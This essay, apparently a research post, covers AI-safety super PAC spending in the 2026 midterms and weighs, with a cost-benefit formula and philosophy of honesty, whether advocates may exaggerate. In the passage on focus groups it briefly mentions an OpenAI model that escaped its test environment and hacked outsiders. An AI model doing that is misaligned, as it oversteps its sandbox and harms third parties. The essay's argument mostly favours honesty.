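Arnold first imagined something like GiveWell, an organization that rates charities, but decided against an organization. Colleagues share a reputation, so each feels pressure not to say anything that might embarrass the others. He preferred independent individuals, who could be wrong or rude without hurting anyone else's reputation.

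He also suggested prediction markets, where people bet on whether an event will happen and the price is an estimate of its probability. People could bet, for example, on whether a candidate will keep a particular promise within five years. Donors could give more weight to the private impressions of someone who had repeatedly predicted betrayals correctly.

A commenter asked who would watch the watchdogs, since at some point people have to trust someone's character. Arnold answered that readers would spot-check the published assessments and that almost anyone could become a watchdog. He expected this to be imperfect but reliable enough to justify many more political donations.

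### Lawsuits, secrecy and cheap promises

A watchdog who calls a candidate dishonest might get sued. American law gives the watchdog considerable protection, because a politician who sues for libel must prove that the watchdog knew the claim was false or recklessly ignored the truth. Still, even a weak lawsuit costs money to fight. "I expect her to break this promise" is safer than "she lied to her last employer", because it is plainly an opinion. Donors would learn more from the accusation, but it may depend on a source who refuses to testify.

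Arnold admitted that he hadn't thought hard about lawsuits. A large coalition could pay for lawyers, but its money would make it a more attractive target for lawsuits. One commenter suggested that the group paying for the defense be separate from the people making the claims. That would protect the money, though the watchdog herself would still need the courage to go through a lawsuit.

The delay in publishing is harder to fix. An assessment that comes out after the election is too late for people who already gave, but it can help the next group of donors, as a frank review of Flynn's campaign might have helped Bores's donors. It helps them only if they know which watchdogs were right last time. Someone also has to decide who sees the private version. If organizers send it only to people they trust, the readers may be the same friends who were already reluctant to criticize the candidate.

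Another commenter doubted that public promises mean much, since everyone complains about lying politicians but few voters punish them. Arnold replied that a public promise is still better than a private assurance, and that single-issue voters do sometimes punish betrayal. He had also assumed that calling AI an existential risk was politically damaging, because so few politicians would do it.

That risk has fallen since he wrote. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* quotes Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, who won decisively in November 2026, attacking tech titans who build bunkers while warning of human extinction. Ossoff may be sincere, but other candidates can now copy him at little risk even if they aren't. The industry has also found that its spending doesn't guarantee loyalty. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds,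 Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI regulations its donors opposed.

Prediction markets would help most with promises specific enough to check. People can settle a bet on whether a congressman will vote for mandatory testing, but not one on whether he will "support AI safety". An obscure House member may attract few bets, so his own campaign could cheaply push up the price. And the market would never show whether a candidate who lost, like Bores, would have kept his promises.

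### What the committees spent in 2026

Leading the Future launched in August 2025. Leading the Future (2026) reported to the Federal Election Commission that it had received $50.3 million and spent $11.0 million by the end of 2025. A rival network, Public First, launched a few months later to support candidates who want stricter rules. Its donors include Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who gave $1 million.

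The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). By the end of the midterms, Public First put its own total at more than $63 million, which may include spending that doesn't appear in federal records of campaign ads. NDTV Profit put Leading the Future's total at $54 million or more.

Much of the money was spent supporting or opposing one candidate, Bores. By 1 December 2026, Public First's Democratic arm had reported spending $18.49 million for or against candidates, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Of that, $15.03 million, or 81 percent, went to support Bores. Leading the Future's Democratic arm had spent $18.79 million, of which Transformer's *Think Big* page attributes $8.16 million to opposing him.

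Ten of the 17 congressional candidates that Public First backed won, as did at least 41 of the 48 that Leading the Future backed. These win rates are weak evidence of whose money was more effective, because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats. Public First's winners included Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had both written state AI laws. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending went to contested general elections, and campaign finance experts told him that the networks had noticed how unpopular AI had become.

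Beating Bores may have hurt the industry more than it helped. A week later, Public First's nonprofit arm announced it had raised $20 million in ten days (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million gift to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees objected.

### Whether the safety side kept higher standards

Many AI safety advocates ask AI companies to be more transparent, so people can fairly expect transparency from the committees that represent them. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* found that Public First Action, the network's nonprofit arm, was legally passing money to super PACs without naming its donors. In April 2026, the article put the amount at $5.5 million or more. By the end of September, the Democratic arm had raised $20.7 million, about $15.4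 million of it from the nonprofit. Voters in Manhattan therefore couldn't learn who had supplied roughly three quarters of the money behind the ads for Bores.

Anthropic had given the nonprofit $20 million but barred it from spending the money on federal elections. That condition keeps Anthropic's money out of the ads, but the nonprofit can use it to pay other bills, which leaves more of its remaining funds for campaigns. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000 under his own name, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". It is standard in American politics, but that is a poor defense for people who claim to hold themselves to a higher standard than most political groups.

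Leading the Future named the donors to its super PACs, though it also funds a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. Its conduct was worse in other ways. It attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data analysis company, while taking money from Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale. *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026), from the watchdog group Campaign Legal Center, alleges that two of the network's super PACs used shell companies to hide how they spent their money. Another watchdog group raised concerns about possible illegal coordination between Bores's campaign and Dream NYC, a super PAC that supported him.

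Both networks also had a reason to avoid talking about AI, and the Texas Tribune (2026) reported that most ads by AI super PACs didn't explicitly mention it. In one ad for a Texas candidate, an industry committee promised that she would advance "American innovation", back law enforcement and make life more affordable. A voter who liked the ad might well feel tricked to learn that AI investors had paid for it because of how the candidate was likely to vote on AI.

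Members of the AI safety community disagree about how honest it is. One wrote that he would be proud to belong to it, whatever the super PACs said, as long as it kept its high standards. Another replied that it had no particular claim to integrity. He thought people were more likely to meet a deliberate effort to mislead them when dealing with the community than when dealing with a political party or a church. He also thought its members were unusually good at planning how to change other people's beliefs and too ready to justify deception by its results. A third reported never having seen this in ten years in the community.

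They were partly talking about different people. The critic counted employees of AI companies as about half the community, and his examples were mostly heads of organizations, including Bankman-Fried. His ranking is an impression, and we can learn little from it about a typical researcher or donor. But donors who give to a network led by political professionals are trusting those professionals' standards as well as their own.

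### The case for paying advocates

Staying out of politics also has a drawback. Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied Congress. In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, he argued that a policy has almost no chance against organized opponents and ordinary inertia unless people work full time to promote it. He estimated that the field had three governance researchers for every advocate and thought the ratio was backwards. The result, he wrote, was a long list of "orphaned" policies that nobody had worked out in detail or championed in politics.

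He blamed the major funders, which mostly employed academic researchers who naturally saw the value of more research. He wanted the funders to hire staff with political experience. He was also raising money for his own group in the same series of posts, which is a reason to check his ratio before relying on it.

The RAISE Act supports his main point. It became law because a legislator wrote it and pushed it through. But it doesn't show that campaign money is the best way to get such laws, since Bores passed the act before any super PAC supported him.

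One commenter on Arnold's post thought AI regulation had failed instead because advocates either ask for something absurd, such as stopping all research forever, or can't say what they want. That is too harsh, since New York and California have passed laws, but if nobody has worked out how a law should operate, a skilled lobbyist may get Congress to pass a bad one. Arnold worried about this too, and his list of ways a successful campaign could still fail included well-meaning experts being wrong about which controls will work.

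### Whether AI safety is becoming partisan

Federal candidates almost always run for one party, so a group that funds them risks losing the other party's trust. Floyd Jiuyun Zhang measured a similar loss of trust in an experiment published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023. The scientific journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. The following summer, Zhang randomly assigned 4,260 Americans to read about either the endorsement or the journal's new visual design.

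Reading about the endorsement greatly lowered Trump supporters' trust in *Nature* and also lowered their trust in scientists generally. It made them far less likely to ask for *Nature* articles about vaccines when Zhang offered them. Trust rose slightly among Biden supporters, but most of those changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Zhang found little evidence that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of either candidate.

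The journal lost trust and gained almost nothing. The result may not apply fully to a super PAC, which people don't expect to be neutral. It applies better to researchers who test AI models for dangerous abilities and want both parties to believe their findings. If the public comes to see AI safety as a Democratic cause, Republicans may dismiss the test results along with the campaign ads.

Voters hadn't divided along party lines over AI when the campaigns began. In 2025, the Pew Research Center found that 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. That July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In the NBC exit poll at the midterms, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, a majority so large that it must include many Republicans.

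Politicians and donors have divided more than voters have. Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centers helped Democrats win control of Congress. Miller and colleagues found that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and Greg and Anna Brockman gave $50 million, mostly to Republican campaigns. Several Democrats promised to use their new majority against the tech companies. Republicans who hear this may start to see AI regulation as something Democrats do to Republican donors.

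Both networks have tried to prevent a complete partisan split. Leading the Future has supported Democrats as well as Republicans. Public First has a Republican arm and backed Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who introduced legislation on evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks. But the Republican arm had less than $315,000 left at the end of June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), and Public First had put far more into one Democratic primary than into any other race.

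Advocates still need Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump can veto whatever passes. This matters to individual donors too, because the Federal Election Commission publishes the name and employer of anyone who gives a candidate more than $200. By early June, Transformer had counted 56 contributions to Bores from Anthropic employees, worth $186,000, and 21 from OpenAI employees. If one of those donors later meets a Republican senator to warn that a model is dangerous, the senator's staff can look up the donation beforehand.

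## Estimating the costs and benefits of a single action

Before donating to Bores, an AI company employee could have put numbers on the benefit of a possible ally in Congress and the risk of losing a Republican senator's trust, then compared them.

Suppose an action succeeds with probability q, and success lowers the risk of catastrophe by b percentage points. With probability d, the action also damages trust in the community or the community's own judgment. The community's later work would otherwise have lowered the risk by R points, and the damage removes a fraction f of that reduction. The action is worth taking if

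q × b > d × f × R

The left side is the expected benefit and the right side is the expected cost. Dividing both sides by d × R gives the largest loss she should accept, f*:

f* = (q × b) / (d × R)

The EA Forum entry *Naive vs. sophisticated consequentialism* describes the mistake someone makes by looking only at q × b. Consequentialists judge actions by their results, and naive ones count only the direct and immediate results. The right side of the formula is meant to cover the indirect and later results.

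### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An advocate is considering an exaggeration that has a 30 percent chance of getting a law passed, and the law would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The expected benefit is 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.03 points. She expects the community's later work to lower the risk by 2 points, but she thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the exaggeration damages that work. If the damage would remove a fraction f of the 2-point reduction, the expected loss is 0.5 × 2 × f, or f points. The largest acceptable value of f is therefore 0.03, or 3 percent of the later work's benefit.

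If the damage removes 2 percent of the later risk reduction, the expected loss is 0.02 percentage points, and the exaggeration still has a net benefit of 0.01 points. If it removes 5 percent, the exaggeration does a net harm of 0.02 points. If the catastrophe is extinction, the first case saves about 800,000 lives in expectation and the second loses about 1.6 million. The advocate therefore has to know whether her exaggeration would remove 2 percent or 5 percent of the community's later risk reduction, and nobody has measured this.

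The other four numbers are guesses too. If her estimates of b and R could each be off by a factor of three in either direction, the largest acceptable loss could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 27 percent.

The formula is more useful for showing what she has to believe before she acts. The largest acceptable loss is q/d multiplied by b/R. In the example, b is a twentieth of R, so she believes this one law would achieve a twentieth as much as everything the community does afterward. Few single actions are that important, and the testing law in the town hall lowered the risk by only a hundredth of a point. With that value for b and the other numbers unchanged, the largest acceptable loss is 0.3 percent. But one false claim in one district may well cause a worldwide community a smaller loss than that.

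### Costs and harms outside the formula

The formula treats each act as if it were the only one. Suppose the first exaggeration that comes to light removes 2 percent of the later risk reduction, the second removes another 4 percent because it looks like a habit, the third another 6, and so on. If advocates make ten such claims and five come to light, those five remove 30 percent of R, or 0.6 points, which is twice the expected gain from all ten. An advocate who raised her estimate of f to 4 percent after the first exposure would stop there. But ten advocates in ten states may each do the calculation alone, using 2 percent, and conclude that their own claim is worth making.

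How long the damage lasts matters as much as how bad it is at first. If lost trust makes the community's work 20 percent less effective for one year out of ten, the total loss is about 2 percent, and the exaggeration in the example does more good than harm. If trust never recovers, the loss is 20 percent, and the exaggeration does far more harm than good. An advocate who expects people to forget should explain why, since Schneider's opponents were still quoting him seven years later.

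R also covers only the AI safety community's own work. It leaves out the town that stopped looking for the real cause of its dry wells, and the neighbors whose accurate complaint about gas turbines the county board no longer believes. Adding a term for them would hardly change the result, because almost any harm to a few thousand people looks negligible beside 800,000 lives in expectation. This insensitivity is a reason to distrust the calculation. The townspeople had no say in whether to accept this harm, and their claim not to be tricked doesn't weaken when more is at stake elsewhere.

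Honest acts can fail the test as well. An academic who warned of extinction in 2015 had little chance of changing any law and a good chance of losing her colleagues' respect. By the formula, she should probably have kept quiet. But her warning may have helped persuade people years later, a benefit she could hardly have estimated at the time. Events can also restore the reputation of someone who gave an honest warning, whereas a liar's reputation tends to get worse as people check what she said. An advocate who uses the formula should therefore estimate separately the standing she might lose by being honest and the trust she might lose by deceiving people.

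Success may even raise the risk, in which case b is negative. According to *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, people who warned about superintelligence spread the belief that it was achievable and supremely powerful, which inspired the creation of OpenAI and other leading AI labs, and they are now persuading governments of the same thing. OpenAI's founders cited the danger as a reason for starting the company, but nobody can say how much later such companies would have appeared without the warnings. Leicht also thinks the push for a popular movement is "quite likely to do more harm than good" (*Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*).

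Even a modest chance of backfiring changes the result. Suppose a law has a 75 percent chance of lowering the risk by 0.1 points and a 25 percent chance of raising it by 0.2. The average benefit is then 0.025 points, and the largest acceptable loss falls from 3 percent to 0.75 percent.

### How timelines change the answer

Some people think superintelligence may be only a few years away, and conclude that the community should sacrifice its reputation for honesty now. If AI will be beyond anyone's control in two years, the community has less work ahead of it that a bad reputation could damage. Lowering R from 2 points to 0.5 raises the largest acceptable loss from 3 percent to 12 percent.

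But there is also less time to win back trust. A 20 percent drop lasting one year removes 2 percent of ten years' work, but 10 percent of two years' work. With R at 0.5, the expected loss from such a drop is 0.025 points, so the expected benefit of the exaggeration in the example still exceeds the loss, but only slightly.

However, R may not shrink. Shortly before superintelligence, a government might have only days to decide whether to shut down a dangerous system, and it would rely on a few people who have seen the test results. One credible warning could then matter more than years of ordinary lobbying. If this keeps R at 2 points, the expected loss from the same drop in trust is 0.1 points, more than three times the benefit of the exaggeration.

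The effect of short timelines therefore depends on what an advocate would otherwise be doing. A person who recruits graduate students can reasonably give less weight to work that would produce results in 2040. A researcher whom officials may need to trust in an emergency has more reason to protect her credibility as the emergency approaches. Both should allow for being wrong about the date, because if AI arrives later than they expected, they will need the trust they lost by exaggerating. An advocate who wants to exaggerate also has a motive to believe that time is short.

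### When the estimator has a stake in the answer

The advocate can change the result without making any estimate that looks dishonest. Suppose her exaggeration would really lose 5 percent of the later work, and the largest acceptable loss is 3 percent, so it does net harm. If she raises her estimate of its chance of success from 30 to 40 percent and lowers her estimate of its chance of doing damage from 50 to 40 percent, the largest acceptable loss rises to 5 percent, and the exaggeration breaks even in her calculation. Both changes are small enough that she could make them in good faith, and she would probably feel that she was correcting her earlier pessimism.

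In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that people may have evolved to seize power while sincerely believing that they are doing it for the good of the tribe. The belief feels like a fact about the world, so people can't detect the bias by examining their motives. He called this running on "corrupted hardware" and concluded that when seizing power seems likely to benefit everyone, this may be poor evidence that it would.

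An advocate's judgment that a deception is worthwhile can be poor evidence that it is. Suppose 10 of every 100 tempting deceptions would do more good than harm. An advocate with a stake in the answer approves 9 of those 10, but also 45 of the 90 harmful ones. Only 9 of the 54 deceptions she approves are worthwhile, although each one seemed clearly justified to her. Her approval raises the chance that a deception is worthwhile from 10 percent to about 17 percent.

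Yudkowsky regarded prohibitions on murder or cheating as consequentialist reasoning applied one level up, because people who know that they reason badly about a certain kind of act get better results by ruling it out than by judging each case. He considered the thought experiment in which pushing one person in front of a train is certain to save five, and replied that a human can never be certain of that. He then called this reply a dodge, because life does force such choices on people, and every legal system accepts that some innocent people will go to prison. He would keep the prohibition for humans, but not for a society of AIs whose estimates were accurate.

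The essay is mostly about seizing power, and it asserts its evolutionary story without supporting it. A false statement about wells is a much smaller act, and the advocate may gain nothing from it personally. But political success brings influence, donations and the admiration of friends, which give her reasons to want the answer to be yes. The debaters who came to believe the side they were randomly assigned are better evidence of bias than the evolutionary story, because their only stake was winning a debate.

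The act may also damage the judgment she uses for her next estimate. Once she has repeated the story about the wells and told herself that it did no harm, she has a reason to set f low the next time, because a higher number would mean she had been wrong before. In a thought experiment that LessWrong members often cite, someone offers Gandhi a fortune to take a pill that makes him one percent more willing to commit murder. He could do a lot of good with the money, and one percent seems harmless. But if he takes the pill, he will already be a little less opposed to murder when he considers a second one.

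Karnofsky, who was then helping to run Open Philanthropy, gave a broader warning in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (2022). He argued that maximizing one thing is a terrible idea for people who aren't sure they have chosen the right thing, because they will neglect everything else. Effective altruists try to maximize the good they do, which they can't reliably define or measure. He thought it was unclear, for example, whether a utilitarian, who believes the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, should be honest when honesty makes an argument less persuasive.

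An advocate can count votes, donations and signatures, but she has no count of lost trust. If she is trying to maximize a total, she can easily end up treating that loss as zero.

Karnofsky also imagined that 80 percent of utilitarian effective altruists thought their philosophy supported honesty and 20 percent thought it didn't. He expected the community would then be noticeably dishonest, and that the minority might change what made sense for everyone else. Suppose an official hears one claim from each of five AI safety advocates and later learns that one claim was false. The official then has to check all five or ignore them, so the four honest advocates gain less from their honesty. Even if one careful person could use the formula well, the community might do worse if everyone used it.

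Karnofsky thought most effective altruists avoided these problems because they were moderate people with ordinary values. FTX collapsed about two months later, and he then said he would make that part of the essay less reassuring. A commenter on the original essay had objected that effective altruists face more pressure to be moderate than to be extreme, because they want other people to like them, were raised on common-sense morality, and don't want to embarrass one another. That is probably true of most members, but Karnofsky's argument requires only that a minority resist the pressure.

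### What refusing to act can cost

If the exaggeration in the example would really reduce the later work by only 2 percent, refusing to exaggerate gives up 0.01 points of risk reduction. An advocate who refuses because she distrusts her own judgment has still made a choice that affects other people.

Uncertainty about f doesn't automatically favor refusal either. Suppose she knows that the loss will be either 2 percent or 5 percent. Acting gains 0.01 points at 2 percent and loses 0.02 points at 5 percent, so by the formula she should act if she is more than two-thirds sure of the lower figure. Someone who demanded certainty would turn down many actions worth taking.

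*Naive consequentialism as a thought terminating cliche* (2025) accuses Yudkowsky's readers of noticing only one kind of bias. In its example, a reader fears extinction from AI, the public isn't listening, and someone convinces her that the best way to slow AI is to publish eye-catching articles about its water use and carbon emissions. She finds those arguments weak or even misleading. She has little to gain personally from writing the articles, but she takes great pride in being truthful and would lose that self-image. The essay argues that she is therefore more biased against writing them than in favor, and that dismissing the idea as naive consequentialism lets her avoid thinking about it.

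This is a good objection to the claim that bias always favors breaking the rules. Yudkowsky allowed for it in his essay, writing that minds that overestimated the harm of helping themselves would need the opposite rule. There is some social pressure in that direction on LessWrong, where the reply to him had a score of minus three, although readers may simply have thought it was a bad argument.

But the objection doesn't show that she should write the articles. Biases on both sides don't necessarily cancel out, and she can't easily tell which is larger. She also has more to gain than the essay accounts for. A person whose warnings have been ignored for years may badly want an audience, and these articles would give her one.

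She may also be comparing the articles with the wrong alternative. The formula compares an action with doing nothing, but someone who refuses to mislead people can still speak. Suppose the advocate in the worked example has an honest argument for the same law, with a 20 percent chance of success instead of 30. It also has a 10 percent chance of reducing the community's later work by 2 percent, because some listeners will think she is strange. The expected benefit is 0.02 points and the expected loss is 0.004, for a net gain of 0.016. Even if the exaggeration would reduce the later work by only 2 percent, its net gain would be 0.01, so it would pass the test but still be a worse choice than the honest argument.

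The risk of inaction is a serious objection to honesty only when no honest alternative would work nearly as well. Such cases may exist, and the town hall is meant to be one. But someone already inclined to exaggerate has little reason to search hard for an honest argument, so she will probably miss some alternatives.

### What researchers could measure

Message trials can help an advocate roughly estimate q. Trippenbach and colleagues' *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, while existential risk had the least in every demographic group. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post by a technology founder, describes a preregistered trial that Social Change Lab ran in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults. On the trial's index of willingness to act, environmental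 harms scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, so the trial measured at least one action as well as opinions.

The two sets of results disagree about how well jobs work as a message, and a signature is several steps away from a law. The results could also make an advocate's overall estimate worse. She would have good data showing that environmental messages influence people, but many popular claims on that subject are false, and she would have no data on how trust changes when people find that out. With a precise q and only a guess for f, she would be tempted to act on q.

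Trials can also help her find honest alternatives. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups held in July and August, in which participants recorded their reactions to messages moment by moment. A message in favor of safety rules worked with conservative and liberal men and women when it began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then described an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked outsiders, and ended with possible catastrophes. An advocate could say all of this truthfully. But focus groups are small, and an immediate reaction shows little about what people will believe or do a month later.

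To measure f, researchers would have to ask about trust over a longer period. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey that asked the audience at a Harvard book talk about the size and priority of the risk, before and after the event. People who attend such a talk aren't typical, but researchers could survey a broader group the same way and follow up a year later to ask whether they still trusted the speaker. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) examines how far Americans trust government, companies and AI systems, and how this relates to their support for regulation. Researchers could ask the same questions about AI safety advocates.

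An experiment modeled on Zhang's study of *Nature*'s endorsement would be better still. Researchers could have half the participants read about the AI 2027 graph that didn't come from the model, including Lifland's correction, and then ask everyone how much they trust a warning from an unrelated safety group. If trust scores on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, researchers would need about 1,100 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a three-point drop. That is clearly feasible, since several of the message trials were about that size or larger.

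A three-point drop in trust wouldn't mean that the community had lost 3 percent of its later risk reduction. Most people who trusted advocates less would never make a decision about AI, but a single committee chair who lost trust in them might block a law. The experiment also wouldn't measure any damage to the advocates' own judgment. To detect it, researchers could ask new campaigners factual questions about AI when they start and again a year later, and compare their answers with those of rejected applicants for the same jobs.

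Advocates can improve their estimates by writing down forecasts before they act, such as the chance that a legislator will vote yes or that a newspaper will report a claim as false within a year, and by asking someone with no stake in the campaign to make the same forecasts. The senior governance figure's warning about the March 2023 letter was a forecast of this kind. Nobody can check b or R this way, because whether a catastrophe happens is almost no evidence of a change of a tenth of a percentage point. But if a campaigner gave each of ten claims a 20 percent chance of coming to light and six of them did, her estimate of d was probably about three times too low, and the largest loss she should accept is about a third of what she thought.

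## Firm rules on honesty and decisions that bind a whole community

Listeners decide how far to trust an advocate partly by guessing what sort of person she is. If they thought she would lie whenever she expected a lie to do more good than harm, they would give less weight to everything she told them, including the true parts. An advocate who estimates the harm of each lie separately overlooks this, because she treats trust as something she already has and might lose. Someone who judges acts only by their results can therefore have good reason to follow a firm rule against lying, because a reputation for following it may be worth more than anything she could gain by lying.

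### Choosing as if everyone could see how you choose

Paul Christiano proposed such a rule in *Integrity for consequentialists* (2016). He picks the option with the best results, judging each one as if picking it would cause everyone to know that he is the kind of person who picks it. Suppose a friend has told him a secret, and he could do some good by passing it on. He also considers that the friend might never have told him the secret if they had known he would pass it on. That drawback usually outweighs the good, so he keeps the secret.

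The advocate in the town hall would have to imagine that the representative knows about her habit of repeating false claims about wells when a vote depends on it. The representative then wouldn't believe her, so the lie would gain nothing. Most lies fail this test, because a lie works only on someone who thinks the speaker wouldn't tell it. Silence about extinction does better, because an aide who knew that a visitor leaves out her strangest worry when she has only fifteen minutes could still use what she told him about bioweapons and ask what else worried her.

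Nobody can see Christiano's decisions in advance, but he thinks that pretending they can gives roughly the right answer. People judge him by his past conduct, his reputation, their experience of similar people and their reading of his character, all of which depend partly on how he really decides. Part of his argument relies on updateless decision theory, which tells a person to follow the policy she would have chosen before she learned which situation she was in. Someone who rejects that theory still has to consider her reputation and the reputations of people like her.

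Christiano expects people to react about ten times as strongly when they discover a lie that had a 5 percent chance of coming out as when they discover one that had a 50 percent chance. People who rarely catch cheating have to punish it more severely to deter it. They also have fewer other cases to judge by, and they think worse of someone who cheats because he expects to get away with it. In the formula for a single action, a lower chance of damage would then come with a larger loss if the damage occurs. A 50 percent chance of losing 2 percent of the community's later work and a 5 percent chance of losing 20 percent both give an expected loss of 1 percent.

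Christiano gives reasons for this but no data, and the pattern must stop at some point, since nobody can lose more than all her credibility. Still, an advocate who chooses a lie because it is hard to detect probably reduces the risk to her credibility less than she thinks.

*Integrity for consequentialists* allows some lying. Christiano says he would probably lie if someone asked him a question and refusing to answer would give away what he wanted to hide. He also treats a promise as a strong but not absolute reason to do what he promised. He thought the rule "my word is inviolable" demands too much, since the people he knows who take promises most seriously rarely make any. He also thought it achieves too little, because an ally who keeps only to the letter of his word isn't much more useful than one with no scruples.

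A commenter objected that Christiano hadn't shown that his rule was the best one, and that people trust those who follow ordinary standards of integrity. Christiano answered that he had given arguments, though not airtight ones. *Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints* argues that people find it easier to trust someone who abhors lying than someone who avoids it to protect a reputation, so they may also distrust a person whose integrity rests on a calculation. Six years on, Christiano had moved partway toward this view. He still endorsed his essay, but he had more sympathy for ordinary moral norms and thought his attempts to justify them all by their results had involved some "motivated cognition".

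### Being honest about when you would lie

Eliezer Yudkowsky had long tried never to say anything literally false. But he would lie to the Gestapo about Jews hidden in his attic, so he couldn't truthfully call his rule absolute. In *Meta-Honesty* (2018) he proposed instead that people should be at least as honest as an unusually honest person, and should be completely honest when asked in what circumstances they would lie.

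Suppose a man spent last night hiding a fugitive wanted for selling marijuana, and a friend asks what he was doing. "I can't tell you" would reveal that he had something to hide, so he says he stayed home. If the friend had asked him in general whether he would lie to protect such a fugitive, he would have said yes. He would also have said that he wouldn't lie about a secret date, because he could decline to answer. A friend who knows this and hears that he stayed home can rule out a secret date, but can't rule out that he was hiding a fugitive.

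Yudkowsky stressed that being willing to admit to a lie when asked does not make the lie acceptable. People should be willing to defend each exception in public, even to someone who has never heard of the rule. Pace (2019), in *[Review] Meta-Honesty*, gave an exception of his own. He might tell outright falsehoods to help free a friend he believed a corrupt government had unjustly imprisoned. The town hall advocate would have to tell the town, "I would tell you something false about your wells if it won me a vote." If she can't imagine defending that, she shouldn't make the claim.

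Yudkowsky's essay also cites *The surprising costs of silence*, a paper on seven experiments with 3,883 people. Speakers often thought it more ethical to withhold information than to tell a well-meant lie, while listeners often thought the opposite. Speakers paid more attention to their own guilt, and listeners paid more attention to whether the deception helped or harmed them. The lies in the experiments were meant to benefit the listener, so the results don't justify false claims about water. But they should worry policy staff who feel honest because everything they said was true. An aide who drafted a weaker law because nobody mentioned extinction may not care how carefully the staff chose their words.

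An official could use Yudkowsky's rule by asking an advocate, "Would you ever tell me that a danger is smaller than you think it is?" An advocate who would do this and follows the rule has to admit it. Eli Tyre guessed that many policy people would understate a danger in this way. The rule leaves some room for evasion because it also tells people not to use such questions to uncover particular secrets. Yudkowsky worried that the rule was too subtle and that people would hear it as permission to lie.

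*Reflections on 4 years of meta honesty* (2025) is one person's account of following the rule. The writer used to invent excuses for being late and pretend to know of things they had never heard of, and mostly gave up both habits. They could recall only about four occasions when someone clearly believed them more because of the policy, and they valued the benefits they knew of at less than $1,000. Hardly anyone asked when they would lie, except as a kind of game, and the policy was never much use with people outside their circle in the San Francisco Bay Area. It sometimes distressed them to think that they had once said "I'd never lie about that" and forgotten it. They recommend being very honest but wouldn't go out of their way to recommend this rule to most people.

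The writer describes their life as humdrum, and an official deciding whether to believe a warning about extinction has more reason than a friend to ask such questions. But the account is some evidence that announcing a code of honesty does little to win over strangers, whom advocates mostly need to persuade. The writer also found that people who doubted them usually questioned their knowledge or competence. An official can likewise be sure that an advocate is sincere and still think she is wrong. One commenter suggested that part of the benefit goes to the whole community, which becomes known for taking honesty seriously, and the writer's estimate of $1,000 wouldn't include that part.

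### The case for secret exceptions

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick also judged acts by their results, but concluded that some rules should have secret exceptions. He wrote in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that it may be right to do secretly "what it would be wrong to do in the face of the world", in a passage reproduced in Pomona College's *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine*.

Sidgwick compared lying with celibacy. Universal celibacy would be a disaster, but society can openly permit celibacy because most people want to marry anyway. If society openly permitted useful lies, however, people's aversion to lying would fade. A few careful people might therefore do good by lying, as long as everyone else thinks it wrong. Sidgwick accepted the awkward consequence that this opinion should stay fairly secret.

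By this reasoning, the advocate could repeat the story about the wells, hide from her colleagues that she had done so, and go on telling them never to lie. Christiano's rule forbids this because she would have to imagine that her colleagues knew what she had done.

In *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended Sidgwick. They argued that if results decide whether an act is right, results also decide whether it is right to recommend the act, teach it or blame someone for it. An act can have the best results even though recommending it would have bad ones. Insisting that a right act must be one we can openly recommend therefore assumes that something besides results matters. In a later book, they accepted that if someone rightly breaks a rule in secret and is found out, the public should sometimes condemn that person, since otherwise people would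 stop believing in the rule.

Bernard Williams called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the official residences of British colonial governors, because he had in mind an elite that governs people by a theory it doesn't share with them. In *The point of view of the universe* (2009), he also argued that the theory separates a person's reasons from the dispositions that make up her moral character. The advocate would need a real revulsion against lying for her colleagues to trust her, but she would have to set it aside whenever her estimate favored lying, and if she could do that easily, she probably wouldn't feel much revulsion.

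Brad Hooker argued in *Publicity in morality* (2010) that people must be able to teach moral rules openly and use them to justify themselves to others. In *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules* (2016), he asked how much confidence you would have in people who felt free to lie to you whenever they could convince themselves that it would do more good than harm. He pointed out that de Lazari-Radek and Singer already agree that people should make everyday decisions by public rules, and that blaming someone for following the best procedure can hardly do any good. Hooker thinks that if those rules determine whom we should blame, they also determine which acts are wrong. De Lazari-Radek and Singer can separate blame from wrongness without contradicting themselves, but they then have to call an act right while hoping that everyone who hears of it will condemn it.

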